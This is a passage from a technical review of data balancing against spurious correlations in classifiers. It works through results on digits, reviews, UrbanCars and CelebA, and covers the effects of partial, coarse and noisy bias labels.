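Accuracy on the training distribution fell from 93.7% to 87.1%. This drop is not a real loss, because the first network got part of its accuracy from a colour cue that the balanced data no longer contained.

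### When the text causes the label

The second dataset contains Amazon reviews, and the task is to predict whether readers found a review helpful. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. Schrouff and colleagues added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" and "my". A hidden variable influenced both the suffix and the label, so the two were correlated.

Joint balancing made the model more robust, raising worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9%. But accuracy on the training distribution fell from 65.8% to 57.4%, which Schrouff and colleagues describe as a large loss of performance. The drop alone doesn't show that balancing made the model worse, because the two models were tested on different distributions and the first could use the suffix. On uncorrelated data, the jointly balanced model was slightly better (58.3% against 55.8%). Training-distribution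 accuracy showed a similar drop on the digits, even though balancing worked well there.

A stronger reason to expect a cost is that balancing creates a new correlation between the suffix and the quality of the text. Take a made-up example with 400 reviews, in which the suffix reveals the hidden variable exactly:

| Suffix | Text | Reviews | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 100 | 90 |
| A | Poor | 100 | 40 |
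| B | Good | 100 | 60 |
| B | Poor | 100 | 10 |

Half of the texts with each suffix are good, but the label correlates with the suffix, since 65% of the A reviews and 35% of the B reviews are helpful. Joint balancing therefore gives a weight of 0.77 to helpful A reviews and unhelpful B reviews, and 1.43 to the rest. Good texts with suffix A then have a total weight of 90 × 0.77 + 10 × 1.43 ≈ 83.5 out of 200, or 42%. The same calculation gives 58% for suffix B. Balancing has removed the correlation between suffix and label, but suffix A is now correlated with poor texts.

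The best model on the balanced data would still use the suffix, because among good texts, helpful reviews make up 83% of the weight with suffix A and 74% with suffix B. Schrouff and colleagues found the same side effect in a simulation with a similar structure. After balancing, they used a statistical test and found no dependence between the attribute and the label, but strong evidence of dependence between the attribute and the core feature.

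### When a second factor is unbalanced

For the third dataset, Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross to the digit images, at the top left or top right. The cross was on one particular side in 80% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones. They balanced class and noise colour as before, but not the position of the cross.

The network's accuracy was 76.9% on its balanced training distribution and 64.7% once the cross no longer correlated with the class. Worst-group accuracy was 55.5%. The network therefore relied on the cross as a shortcut even though every colour label was correct. The cross may not explain all of the poor performance, because an additional cue should make the training task easier, yet accuracy on the training distribution was ten points lower than for balanced digits without the cross.

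Balancing one attribute can create a correlation between the class and another attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes an experiment on handwritten digits with a third attribute that was not part of the original spurious correlation. The groups defined by class and bias attribute contained different proportions of this third attribute, so reweighting the groups made it correlate with the class.

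Suppose half of the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds came from one photographer who signs every picture, and no other image has a signature. Before balancing, only 2.5% of waterbirds have a signature, so it is a weak cue for the class. The independence weights count each waterbird on land 14.7 times, which raises that share to 37% and makes the signature a useful cue.

Group DRO has the same problem. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out that minimising the worst loss over known groups doesn't directly control the loss on a group that the labels omit, and can make the model perform worse on that group than ordinary training would.

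### When one feature mixes class and attribute

Some features, which Schrouff and colleagues call entangled, depend on both the class and the attribute. Their example is the colour of an animal's fur, which can depend on the species and the surroundings.

In their fourth dataset, the noise was red if the digit was low and the attribute was 0, and blue for the other three combinations of class and attribute. All four combinations were equally common, so class and attribute were already independent and balancing would have changed nothing. But the colour was still informative, because every image with red noise showed a low digit, and two-thirds of those with blue noise showed a high one. A model that used only the colour would therefore give "high digit" a probability of 0 for red and 2/3 for blue. Its average prediction would be 2/3 when the attribute is 1 and 1/3 when it is 0, so its predictions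 would still depend on the attribute.

In the test images, the noise colour depended only on the attribute. High digits with attribute 0 therefore had red noise, which in training had appeared only on low digits. This probably explains why worst-group accuracy was zero. The test is harsher than one that changes only the correlation, because it also changes how the images are generated. If the test images had followed the training rule, no high digit would have had red noise, and the failure would presumably have been much milder.

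### When balancing is guaranteed to work

Schrouff and colleagues proved that the best model on the jointly balanced data is both risk-invariant and optimal if two conditions hold in the original data:

- For examples of the same class, the core feature carries no information about the attribute.
- For examples with the same attribute value, the rest of the input carries no information about the class or the core feature.

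Write $c$ for the core feature and $r$ for the rest of the input. Together, the conditions mean that $P(c,r\mid y,a)=P(c\mid y)\,P(r\mid a)$. The probability of a class in the balanced data is then

$$Q(y\mid c,r)=\frac{P(y)P(c\mid y)\sum_a P(a)P(r\mid a)}{\sum_{y'}P(y')P(c\mid y')\sum_a P(a)P(r\mid a)}=\frac{P(y)P(c\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}P(y')P(c\mid y')}.$$

The sum over $a$ is the same for every class, so it cancels, and only the core feature matters. Without balancing, the sum would contain $P(a\mid y)$ instead of $P(a)$, so it would differ between classes and the background would remain useful.

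The first digit dataset meets both conditions. The reviews fail the first condition. In the example above, 60% of the helpful reviews with a good text have suffix A, compared with 80% of those with a poor text, because a review with a poor text needed a larger contribution from the hidden variable to be helpful. The cross and the entangled colour fail the second condition, since both carry information about the class even when the attribute is fixed.

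The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing can still help when they fail, as it did with the reviews. They also apply to the best possible model, which training may not find. If a network's features mix the bird with the background so thoroughly that its last layer can't separate them, balanced data alone won't fix this.

### Why balancing first can spoil a penalty

If balancing leaves a gap between groups, a natural next step is to add a regulariser that penalises predictions that depend on the attribute. The right penalty depends on the causal diagram. Predictions should be independent of the attribute within each class if the class causes the image, and independent of it overall if the text causes the label.

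In the original version of the made-up review data, the second penalty does no harm. Half of the texts with each suffix are good, so a model can judge reviews by quality alone and give both suffixes the same average score. After balancing, 42% of the texts with suffix A are good, compared with 58% of those with suffix B. A model that judges by quality now gives the suffixes different average scores, so the penalty pushes it to rely less on quality, which is the core feature.

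Schrouff and colleagues observed this on the Amazon reviews. On the original data, medium and strong penalties made accuracy nearly constant across different strengths of correlation. On balanced data, medium penalties made it less constant, and accuracy was lower overall. They recommend using the penalty without balancing in this case.

On the balanced digit datasets, a penalty within each class made little difference when the colour was purely spurious, but markedly improved worst-group accuracy when the colour was entangled. With the green cross, the penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the network then relied entirely on the cross.

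Balancing and penalties can work together when the diagram is favourable. Müller and Berens assume the same diagram as for the bird photographs. Their networks have one set of features for the main task and another for the bias attribute, with a penalty on dependence between the two. They trained on data in which class and attribute matched 95% of the time, then reversed the correlation for testing. The table gives the AUC for the main task, in percent.

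| Training | Digits (bias: line thickness) | Chest X-rays (bias: sex) | Retinal scans (bias: artificial filter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Balancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Distance correlation penalty | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Balancing and distance correlation | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| MMD penalty | 91 | 49 | 82 |
| Balancing and MMD | 97 | 77 | 93 |

Distance correlation is zero only if the two sets of features are independent. Adding a distance correlation penalty to balancing improved results by one point on two datasets and by eight on the retinal scans, where results for balancing alone varied a lot between runs. Most of the improvement on the X-rays came from balancing.

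Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ. Schrouff and colleagues used it to compare predictions for different attribute values, which is a sensible use. Müller and Berens used it to make the two sets of features similarly distributed, but that doesn't make them independent, since two identical copies would have a penalty of zero even though each determines the other. This may be why adding MMD to balancing lowered the AUC on X-rays from 84 to 77.

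### When a group is empty

Even with perfect labels, a group may have no examples. If every X-ray of a collapsed lung in a collection shows a chest drain, the group of collapsed lungs without a drain is empty. Its weight is undefined, and reweighting the other groups cannot make up for the missing examples.

Suppose the Waterbirds dataset contained no waterbirds on land. Class and background are independent only if the share of images showing waterbirds on land equals the share showing waterbirds times the share showing land. The first share is zero, so one of the other two must also be zero. Resampling could therefore achieve independence only by discarding every waterbird or every image with a land background. Discarding the land images would leave a usable dataset of birds on water, but it would not determine how the model behaves on land. If landbirds on water were also missing, discarding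 the land images would leave only waterbirds, and the model could not learn to distinguish the two classes.

More elaborate forms of reweighting have the same limit. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) describes a large family of methods that minimise the loss on the worst distribution near the training distribution. These distributions must give zero probability to anything with zero probability in training, so the methods cannot give weight to a group with no training examples.

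Someone has to collect the missing examples or create them with an image generator. *DDB* (2025) proposes starting from common images of another class and changing the core feature but not the background, for example by turning a landbird on land into a waterbird on land. The method then filters out poor images.

Leaving a subgroup out of the training data does not always reduce accuracy on that subgroup. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size, varying one subgroup's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not fine-tuning had included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not been fine-tuned on images from that source. Alloula and colleagues propose that a subgroup's share matters more when the pretrained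 model represents the subgroups very differently.

These results are encouraging for pretrained models, but the experiments were an easier test than Waterbirds with an empty group. The models' pretraining data already included every subgroup. The experiments also removed a whole subgroup, such as all older patients, instead of only the older patients with the disease, so they did not leave age and disease perfectly correlated.

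### Which cases the benchmarks resemble

Balancing does work well on the standard benchmarks, as Youbi Idrissi and colleagues showed in 2021. Waterbirds closely resembles the first digit dataset, because its birds and backgrounds come from separate photographs and a waterbird's appearance has little to do with what is behind it. UrbanCars has the same structure if we balance both the background and the object, but if we balance only one, it resembles the digits with the green cross.

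In real photographs, ducks probably appear on grass more often than many seabirds do, so even among waterbirds, the bird's appearance would carry some information about the background. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) allows for this with a diagram in which a hidden environment affects the core feature itself, and it credits group balancing with eliminating the environment's effect. But if the environment influences which kind of waterbird appears, balancing only by class and background would not remove that influence.

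CelebA is harder to classify. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network on 4,096 balanced portraits, which raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%. Pretraining on ImageNet raised it to 72.6%, still well below the overall accuracy of 87.4%. Using a penalty on the original data instead gave a worst-group accuracy of 14.6%. They take this as a sign of a second confounder, as with the green cross, although they found no major one among the labelled attributes. The choice of network and settings could also explain part of the gap, since group subsampling reached 85.6% in the 2021 comparison with a similar number of images.

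The two text benchmarks look less favourable to balancing. In CivilComments, people labelled the comments after reading them, so the text causes the label, as with the Amazon reviews. In MultiNLI, people wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so the class causes the text. But negation words also carry meaning, so the negation feature is at least partly entangled.

The results in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) fit this pattern. Retraining the classifier with reweighting or subsampling gave worst-group accuracies of 81% to 87% on the two image benchmarks and 56% to 67% on the two text benchmarks. This is weak evidence for the causal explanation, since the text tasks may be harder. Group DRO also did worse on the text benchmarks, with 78% on MultiNLI and 69% on CivilComments.

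Youbi Idrissi and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into success on these benchmarks. Small subsamples seem enough to solve them, so either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods don't make good use of all the data.

### Finding the right diagram

Following Schrouff and colleagues' advice requires knowing the causal graph, and Alloula and colleagues consider causal frameworks difficult to apply in practice. Small mistakes in the graph can matter. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) searched for similar causal graphs under which the same fairness practice has different effects, and found equivalent graphs with different fairness outcomes.

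*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) tries to infer the structure from data collected in several environments, such as different hospitals. Each of its three candidate structures implies that certain variables are independent. The method looks for features that predict the class well, and selects the structure whose independence condition these features come closest to meeting. On simulated data with 5,000 examples, it chose the right structure at least 95% of the time.

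The image results are much less convincing. On coloured digits with a reversed correlation, the method reached 45.2% accuracy, against 27.2% for ordinary training. But the task has two classes, so guessing would give about 50%. Behnam and Wang also used the test environment to choose the penalty's strength. None of the three structures exactly fitted a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

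## What happens when only some of the biases are labelled?

Suppose only the backgrounds in UrbanCars have labels. Each class has 3,800 images with a matching background and 200 with a mismatched one, so subsampling to equal groups keeps 200 of each per class, or 800 images across the two classes. The background now matches the class half the time and no longer helps to predict it. But the object still matches the class in 95% of the images. A network that used only the object would classify 760 of the 800 correctly, and the subsampling adds no penalty for ignoring the car.

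### Errors that the background used to prevent

An attribute that matches the class 95% of the time changes the log-odds by ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94, towards the right class if it matches and away from it if it doesn't. Within each class of UrbanCars, the car, background and object vary independently, so their contributions add up. Write $c$ for the car, $b$ for the background, $o$ for the object, and $y$ and $y'$ for the two classes. After balancing class against background, the log-odds are

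$$\ln\frac{Q(y\mid c,b,o)}{Q(y'\mid c,b,o)}=\ln\frac{P(c\mid y)}{P(c\mid y')}+\underbrace{\ln\frac{Q(b\mid y)}{Q(b\mid y')}}_{0}+\ln\frac{P(o\mid y)}{P(o\mid y')}.$$

The background term is zero because each background is now equally common in both classes, while the object term is the same as before. If the car itself contributes $C$ towards the right class, the total for each kind of image is:

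| Image | Before balancing | After balancing the background |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object match | C + 5.89 | C + 2.94 |
| Only the background mismatches | C | C + 2.94 |
| Only the object mismatches | C | C − 2.94 |
| Neither matches | C − 5.89 | C − 2.94 |

Suppose the car's appearance is 90% reliable, so that $C$ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 when it points to the right class. Before balancing, the model correctly classifies an image in which only the object mismatches, because the background cancels out the object. After balancing, the model no longer uses the background, an irrelevant cue that happened to help here. The total falls to about −0.75 and the model gets the image wrong, even though it gives the object no more weight than before.

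Alavi derived the same rule for edits that randomise a shortcut. Balancing has the same effect as long as the attributes are independent within each class. Let $U$ be the set of shortcuts that the remedy leaves alone and $s_j$ the log-odds contribution of shortcut $j$. The model gets an image right if and only if

$$C+\sum_{j\in U,\ \text{match}}s_j-\sum_{j\in U,\ \text{mismatch}}s_j>0.$$

For the hardest images, in which every remaining shortcut mismatches, the left side is $C-\sum_{j\in U}s_j$. This can only increase as $U$ shrinks, so removing one more shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy over all the groups, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. In UrbanCars, if the car is no more reliable than the object ($C \le \ln 19$), balancing the background makes the model fail on images where only the object mismatches.

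Alavi also simulated this with logistic regression. Accuracy changed in the predicted direction in 99.4% of 19,200 combinations of edits and groups. This close agreement is unsurprising because the simulated data met the theory's assumptions. When Alavi edited only half of the training examples, the edited shortcuts kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

### The UrbanCars experiment

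Li and colleagues tested partial labels on UrbanCars in 2022. They gave four methods bias labels for the background, the object, or both. The validation labels, which determined when training stopped, covered the same attributes in each case.

Three of the methods were group DRO, subsampling and last-layer retraining. The fourth, domain-independent training, gives each value of the labelled attribute its own final classifier on top of shared features. It then combines the classifiers' scores for a new image. If the labelled attribute is the background, for example, each classifier is trained on images with only one background, so the background can't help it tell the classes apart.

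The table shows accuracy on the training distribution and how far the other accuracies fall below it, averaged over six runs. Ordinary training appears three times because the validation labels differed.

| Labels | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Ordinary (ERM) | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| | Group DRO | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
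| | Domain-independent | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| | Subsampling | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| Background | Ordinary (ERM) | 97.8 | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| | Group DRO | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| | Domain-independent | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| | Subsampling | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
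| Object | Ordinary (ERM) | 97.6 | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 |
| | Group DRO | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| | Domain-independent | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| | Subsampling | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

Every method reduced all three gaps when it had labels for both attributes, but with labels for only one, it reduced that attribute's gap and widened the other. The effect was largest for subsampling, which increased the object gap from 11.3 to 36.4 points when it used only background labels, and the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points when it used only object labels. Li and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

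Last-layer retraining widened the unlabelled gap the least, but it also narrowed the labelled gap the least. The method may be capable of better results than these, because Li and colleagues refitted the layer on a balanced part of the original training data, and Kirichenko and colleagues had found that this works less well than using held-out data.

The gaps can't show whether a network relies more on the unlabelled attribute or has only lost the help of the labelled one. To separate the two, we can add each gap back to the in-distribution accuracy and average the results over images with and without a match on the labelled attribute:

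| Labels | Method | Only the unlabelled attribute mismatches | Both mismatch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Ordinary (ERM) | 86.5 | 29.3 | 57.9 |
| | Group DRO | 69.1 | 39.5 | 54.3 |
| | Domain-independent | 67.7 | 69.5 | 68.6 |
| | Subsampling | 56.2 | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 83.8 | 38.5 | 61.2 |
| Object | Ordinary (ERM) | 82.2 | 28.8 | 55.5 |
| | Group DRO | 64.3 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
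| | Domain-independent | 58.1 | 58.4 | 58.3 |
| | Subsampling | 32.9 | 30.7 | 31.8 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 78.3 | 32.5 | 55.4 |

Subsampling with background labels almost eliminated the network's reliance on the background. Its accuracy on images with mismatched objects was 56% to 57% whether or not the background matched. Average accuracy hardly changed, so most of the increase in the object gap comes from errors that moved from one group to another, as the log-odds calculation predicts. Domain-independent training raised average accuracy by more than ten points.

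Subsampling with object labels, however, lowered average accuracy on mismatched backgrounds from 55.5% to 31.8%, so the network did come to rely more on the background relative to the car. The log-odds calculation can't explain this, because it assumes that the car's contribution stays the same. One possible reason is that subsampling left only 800 images, too few to learn much about cars but enough to learn about backgrounds, which the network picks up sooner than objects. Subsampling with background labels also left 800 images, but the remaining shortcut was the object, which networks learn more slowly.

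In all eight cases with partial labels, accuracy on images where both attributes mismatched was higher than with ordinary training. This agrees with Alavi's result about the hardest images. So partial labels can be worth using if mismatches tend to occur together, but can be harmful if most new images break only the unlabelled correlation.

### Why worst-group accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

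If only the object is labelled, worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among four groups, each of which mixes matching and mismatched backgrounds. If the validation set comes from the same source as the training set, 95% of the backgrounds match, so failures on mismatched backgrounds barely affect the result.

Accuracy on images where only the background mismatches falls from 82.2% with ordinary training to 32.9% with subsampling that uses object labels. Yet worst-group accuracy seems to rise by almost nine points if the groups are defined by object labels alone. Accuracy on images with a mismatched object would be 0.95 × 95.6 + 0.05 × 30.7 ≈ 92.4% with subsampling, and the same calculation gives 83.7% for ordinary training. Both figures ignore differences between the two classes.

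Li and colleagues balanced their validation set on both attributes, which makes the problem easier to notice. On such a set, accuracy on mismatched objects would be about 63%, far below the 93% on the training distribution. But building the set normally requires the missing labels, and you couldn't tell from the low accuracy alone that the background was the cause.

Even complete labels don't solve this if worst-group accuracy is the only measure. Averaged over the two classes, accuracy on the worst combination of attributes rose slightly here, from 28.8% to 30.7%, which alone would suggest an improvement. The gaps for each attribute reveal the damage, but a network that performs poorly on all groups can also have small gaps. Subsampling with both labels had a combined gap of only 6.3 points, but its accuracy on those images was 64.8%, below the 69.5% of domain-independent training with background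 labels alone.

### What it costs to label every attribute

The obvious remedy is to label every attribute, but the rarest groups shrink quickly as attributes are added. With $k$ two-valued attributes and two classes, there are $2^{k+1}$ groups. If each attribute matches the class 95% of the time, independently of the others, a class of 4,000 images has on average $4{,}000\times0.05^k$ images in which no attribute matches the class.

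| Labelled attributes | Groups | Images in each of the rarest groups | Images kept if all groups are equal | Images kept if class is only independent of the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 800 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.5 on average | usually none | about 115 |

Li and colleagues' subsampled network had to learn from the 80 images in the second row, which probably explains most of its drop in accuracy to 71.1%. Bender and colleagues argue that methods that use group labels work poorly when there are several spurious correlations. They were arguing for an alternative, but the subsampling result supports their criticism.

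The groups don't all have to be the same size, though. The class is independent of both attributes as long as the two classes are equally common within every combination of background and object. There are 190 urban cars and 190 country cars with an urban background and a country object, and the same numbers with a country background and an urban object, so all of these images can stay. Where background and object agree, the rarer class has only 10 images, so subsampling keeps 10 from each class. This leaves 2 × 380 + 2 × 20 = 800 images, ten times as many as with equal groups.

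Li and colleagues did not test this version. The background and the object would conflict in most of its images, which could change how the model trains. The difficulty would also return with a third attribute, which reduces the total to about 115.

Methods that keep all the data are less affected by small groups. Domain-independent training reached 89.0% in-distribution accuracy with almost no gaps, but it needs both labels on all 8,000 images.

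### Labels that are too coarse

One label may also cover several attributes. In one version of CivilComments, for example, the label records only whether a comment mentions any of eight identities. The network's input is the full comment, so it can still distinguish between those identities.

Take a made-up example with 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments. Each comment mentions at most one of two identities, A and B.

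| Comments that mention | Toxic | Harmless | Share toxic | Share toxic after balancing on the merged label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 100 | 75% | 64% |
| B | 200 | 200 | 50% | 37.5% |
| A or B | 500 | 300 | 62.5% | 50% |

Joint balancing on the merged label gives toxic comments with a mention a weight of 400/500 = 0.8, and harmless comments with a mention a weight of 400/300 ≈ 1.33. Mentions as a whole then no longer predict toxicity, but mentions of A still do, and mentions of B, which were uncorrelated with toxicity before, now predict that a comment is harmless.

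The odds that a comment is toxic are three times as high for A as for B, both before and after balancing. A weight that depends only on the class and the merged label can't change that ratio, because it multiplies the counts for A and B by the same number. Worst-group accuracy over the merged groups doesn't show the difference between A and B either, because it averages over the identities.

A separate yes-or-no label for each of the eight identities would fix this, but crossing them all with the class gives $2^9=512$ groups instead of four, many of which would be empty. One compromise is to measure each identity separately, with 16 overlapping groups such as "toxic and mentions Muslims". That would expose an error concentrated on one identity, but not necessarily errors on comments that mention two.

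When labels are coarse or missing, the mix of images or texts within a group can change without the labels showing it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) points out that group DRO has no protection against this, because it assumes that each group looks the same in testing as in training. If only the background is labelled, for example, group DRO assumes that 95% of the objects in every group will still match in testing.

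Jo and colleagues relax this assumption. Their method is designed for the worst case in which every example of a group moves a limited distance in the network's feature space, while its class stays the same. The limit for group $g$ is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $\epsilon$ is a tuned constant, so examples in smaller groups can move further. They report that existing methods failed when the composition of the rare groups differed between training and testing, while theirs remained accurate.

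The method might also help with a missing attribute, but swapping an urban object for a rural one could require a much larger change than the limit allows. Raising the limit would also allow changes to the car.

### How general is the effect?

The independence of the two attributes in UrbanCars matters a lot. In the next table, each attribute matches the class in 95% of the class's 4,000 images, but the number of images where both mismatch varies. The last column shows how often the object matches after balancing the background.

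| Relation between the attributes | Both match | Only the background matches | Only the object matches | Neither matches | Object matches after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, as in UrbanCars | 3,610 | 190 | 190 | 10 | 95.0% |
| Usually mismatch together | 3,780 | 20 | 20 | 180 | 54.7% |
| Never mismatch together | 3,600 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 97.4% |

If both attributes usually mismatch the class in the same images, balancing the data on one also removes most of the other's correlation with the class. If they never do, balancing makes the unlabelled shortcut stronger. Chest drains and ECG cables may be an example of the favourable case, if both are more common in seriously ill patients. Checking which case applies requires labelling both attributes on at least a sample of the images.

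The strength of each shortcut also matters. *MiMu* (2025) compares a strong shortcut (the background) with a weak one (a watermark of varying font, size and position). Networks trained with both performed worse than those trained with only the watermark but better than those trained with only the background, which *MiMu* attributes to reduced reliance on the background. If shortcuts compete in this way, removing a weak one could increase reliance on a strong one, as seems to have happened when Li and colleagues subsampled with object labels. Alavi's formula does not account for this competition.

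Some further evidence suggests that the effect isn't limited to UrbanCars. The digits with a green cross, described earlier, show the same failure when the colours are fully labelled but a second factor is not. Alavi also trained ResNet-18 networks to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the class 95% of the time, and Alavi tested all 16 combinations of edited and unedited shortcuts. The abstract reports that accuracy in deep networks changed in the predicted directions and that worst-group accuracy never fell as the edits covered more shortcuts. These tests again use independent shortcuts of equal frequency, so they don't show what happens when the attributes are related.

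Boland and colleagues trained networks on X-rays and skin photographs with two artificial shortcuts at once, one tied to the diseased class and the other to the healthy class. Their method did better than group DRO at every strength of correlation they tried, and usually came close to a network trained on clean images. They did not vary which shortcuts had labels, so the experiment doesn't test partial labelling directly.

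The comparison with group DRO is also weak, because group DRO did badly in this study even with a single shortcut. When a fixed square matched the class in 95% of the X-rays, it changed the detection rate by 0.98 for group DRO and 0.91 for ordinary training, on a scale where 0 means no effect. The study is more useful for showing that its own method didn't need a list of shortcuts, only a hand-picked set of images free of both shortcuts. Such a set is easy to select when researchers have added the shortcuts themselves, but much harder when nobody knows what to exclude.

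Researchers have found similar side effects in language models, though with methods that don't rebalance training data. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) applied four debiasing techniques to ten models, targeting one type of bias at a time. It measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype. Reducing one bias often increased others or made the model less coherent. The test has only 78 items on religion, so results for that category are uncertain by several percentage points.

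*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trained three language models to reduce gender bias and then measured fairness across nine attributes. Fairness improved overall, but in ambiguous contexts it became significantly worse for physical appearance in all three models. Correcting one bias can therefore worsen another, though the cause here may have little to do with the cause in UrbanCars.

### Which attribute to label first

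If labelling every attribute isn't feasible, Alavi's rule suggests labelling the strongest shortcut first. Suppose the core feature matches the class 98% of the time, and three independent shortcuts match it 99%, 90% and 80% of the time. The core feature contributes 3.89 to the log-odds, and the shortcuts contribute 4.60, 2.20 and 1.39.

The core feature can outweigh the two weaker shortcuts even if both mismatch (2.20 + 1.39 = 3.59), but it can't outweigh the strongest one (4.60). Labelling and removing only the strongest shortcut is therefore better here than labelling and removing the two weaker ones, and the remaining attributes don't need labels.

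On UrbanCars, the background and object shortcuts are equally frequent, but networks learn the background more readily. For three of the four methods, background labels gave higher accuracy on the worst combination of attributes than object labels did. With subsampling, accuracy was 56.2% using background labels and 30.7% using object labels. Frequency alone is therefore not a reliable guide to which shortcut is strongest, and the choice of which to label also has to depend on how easily the network learns each one.

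## How many bias labels are enough, and how accurate must they be?

When only a few hundred examples are labelled for the chosen attribute, balancing just those examples would waste the rest of the data. The usual alternative is to train a second model to recognise the attribute, use it to predict the missing labels, and then balance the whole training set. This often takes few labels, probably because a feature that works as a shortcut tends to be easy to learn. But some predictions will be wrong, and a small error rate can undo much of the balancing if bias-conflicting examples are rare.

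### Guessing the missing labels

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, assume that the training set has no bias labels and that a much smaller set has them. They use half of the small set to train an attribute predictor and the other half to tune it. The predictor also learns from the unlabelled images, by treating its own confident guesses as if they were correct. Its loss is

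$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\big[\text{CE}(\hat p(\cdot\mid x),a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\max_{a}\hat p(a\mid x)\ge\tau\}\;\text{CE}(\hat p(\cdot\mid x),\hat a(x))\big],$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, $\hat p(a\mid x)$ is the predicted probability of attribute value $a$, $\hat a(x)$ is the most likely value, and $\tau$ is a confidence threshold.

A predictor that learns from its own predictions can become more confident in its mistakes. Nam and colleagues therefore divide the unlabelled images into three parts and train three predictors, each of which labels the part it has not trained on. With labels for 10% of the CelebA validation set, this raised the predictors' accuracy on blond men from 76.3% to 83.6%.

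Large groups can also crowd out small ones. With a single threshold on CelebA, only 0.68% of the predictor's training examples were in the "blond man" group. Nam and colleagues raised that share to 29.5% by fixing the threshold at 0.95 for the smallest group and choosing the others so that every group contributes about equally. They then give every training image a pseudo-label, however uncertain, and use group DRO to train the final model on the pseudo-labelled images. They reuse the small labelled set for validation.

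The table shows worst-group accuracy for different numbers of bias labels.

| Bias labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the validation set | 87.1 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 69.5 |
| 10% of the validation set | 88.9 | 90.0 | – | – |
| 20% of the validation set | 88.9 | 88.9 | – | – |
| Whole validation set | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Training and validation sets (group DRO) | 89.2 | 88.5 | 76.6 | 69.1 |
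| Whole validation set (ordinary training) | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |

Pseudo-labels worked about as well as true labels on all four datasets. They scored slightly higher on CelebA, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Using even 5% of the validation set (993 portraits on CelebA) gave most of the benefit.

The Waterbirds results understate how many bias labels the method needs. With 10% of the validation set, the predictor trained on 58 labelled images, but six of them came from the rarest group, waterbirds on land, because the validation set has balanced backgrounds. A random sample of 58 training images would include 0.7 images from that group on average, and someone would have to label about 500 to find six. For the image datasets, Nam and colleagues also took some of group DRO's settings from earlier work that had used bias labels for tuning.

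### What a 5% error rate does to balancing

Consider a class with 950 bias-aligned and 50 bias-conflicting examples, and suppose that 5% of the bias labels in each group are wrong. Then 47.5 aligned examples carry the label "conflicting", as do 47.5 of the conflicting ones (on average), so half of the examples with this label are really aligned. The 905 examples with the label "aligned" include 2.5 conflicting ones. Giving the two labelled groups equal weight yields

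$$\tfrac12\times\frac{47.5}{95}+\tfrac12\times\frac{2.5}{905}\approx 25\%$$

conflicting examples, instead of the intended 50%.

In general, if a share $c$ of the class is conflicting and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the share of conflicting examples after balancing is

$$\frac12\left[\frac{c(1-e)}{c(1-e)+(1-c)e}+\frac{ce}{ce+(1-c)(1-e)}\right].$$

| Conflicting examples before balancing | After balancing, 1% errors | 5% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
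|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.0% | 8.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 42.0% | 25.1% | 16.4% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 48.2% | 42.0% | 36.0% | 27.9% |
| 40% | 49.6% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 43.5% |

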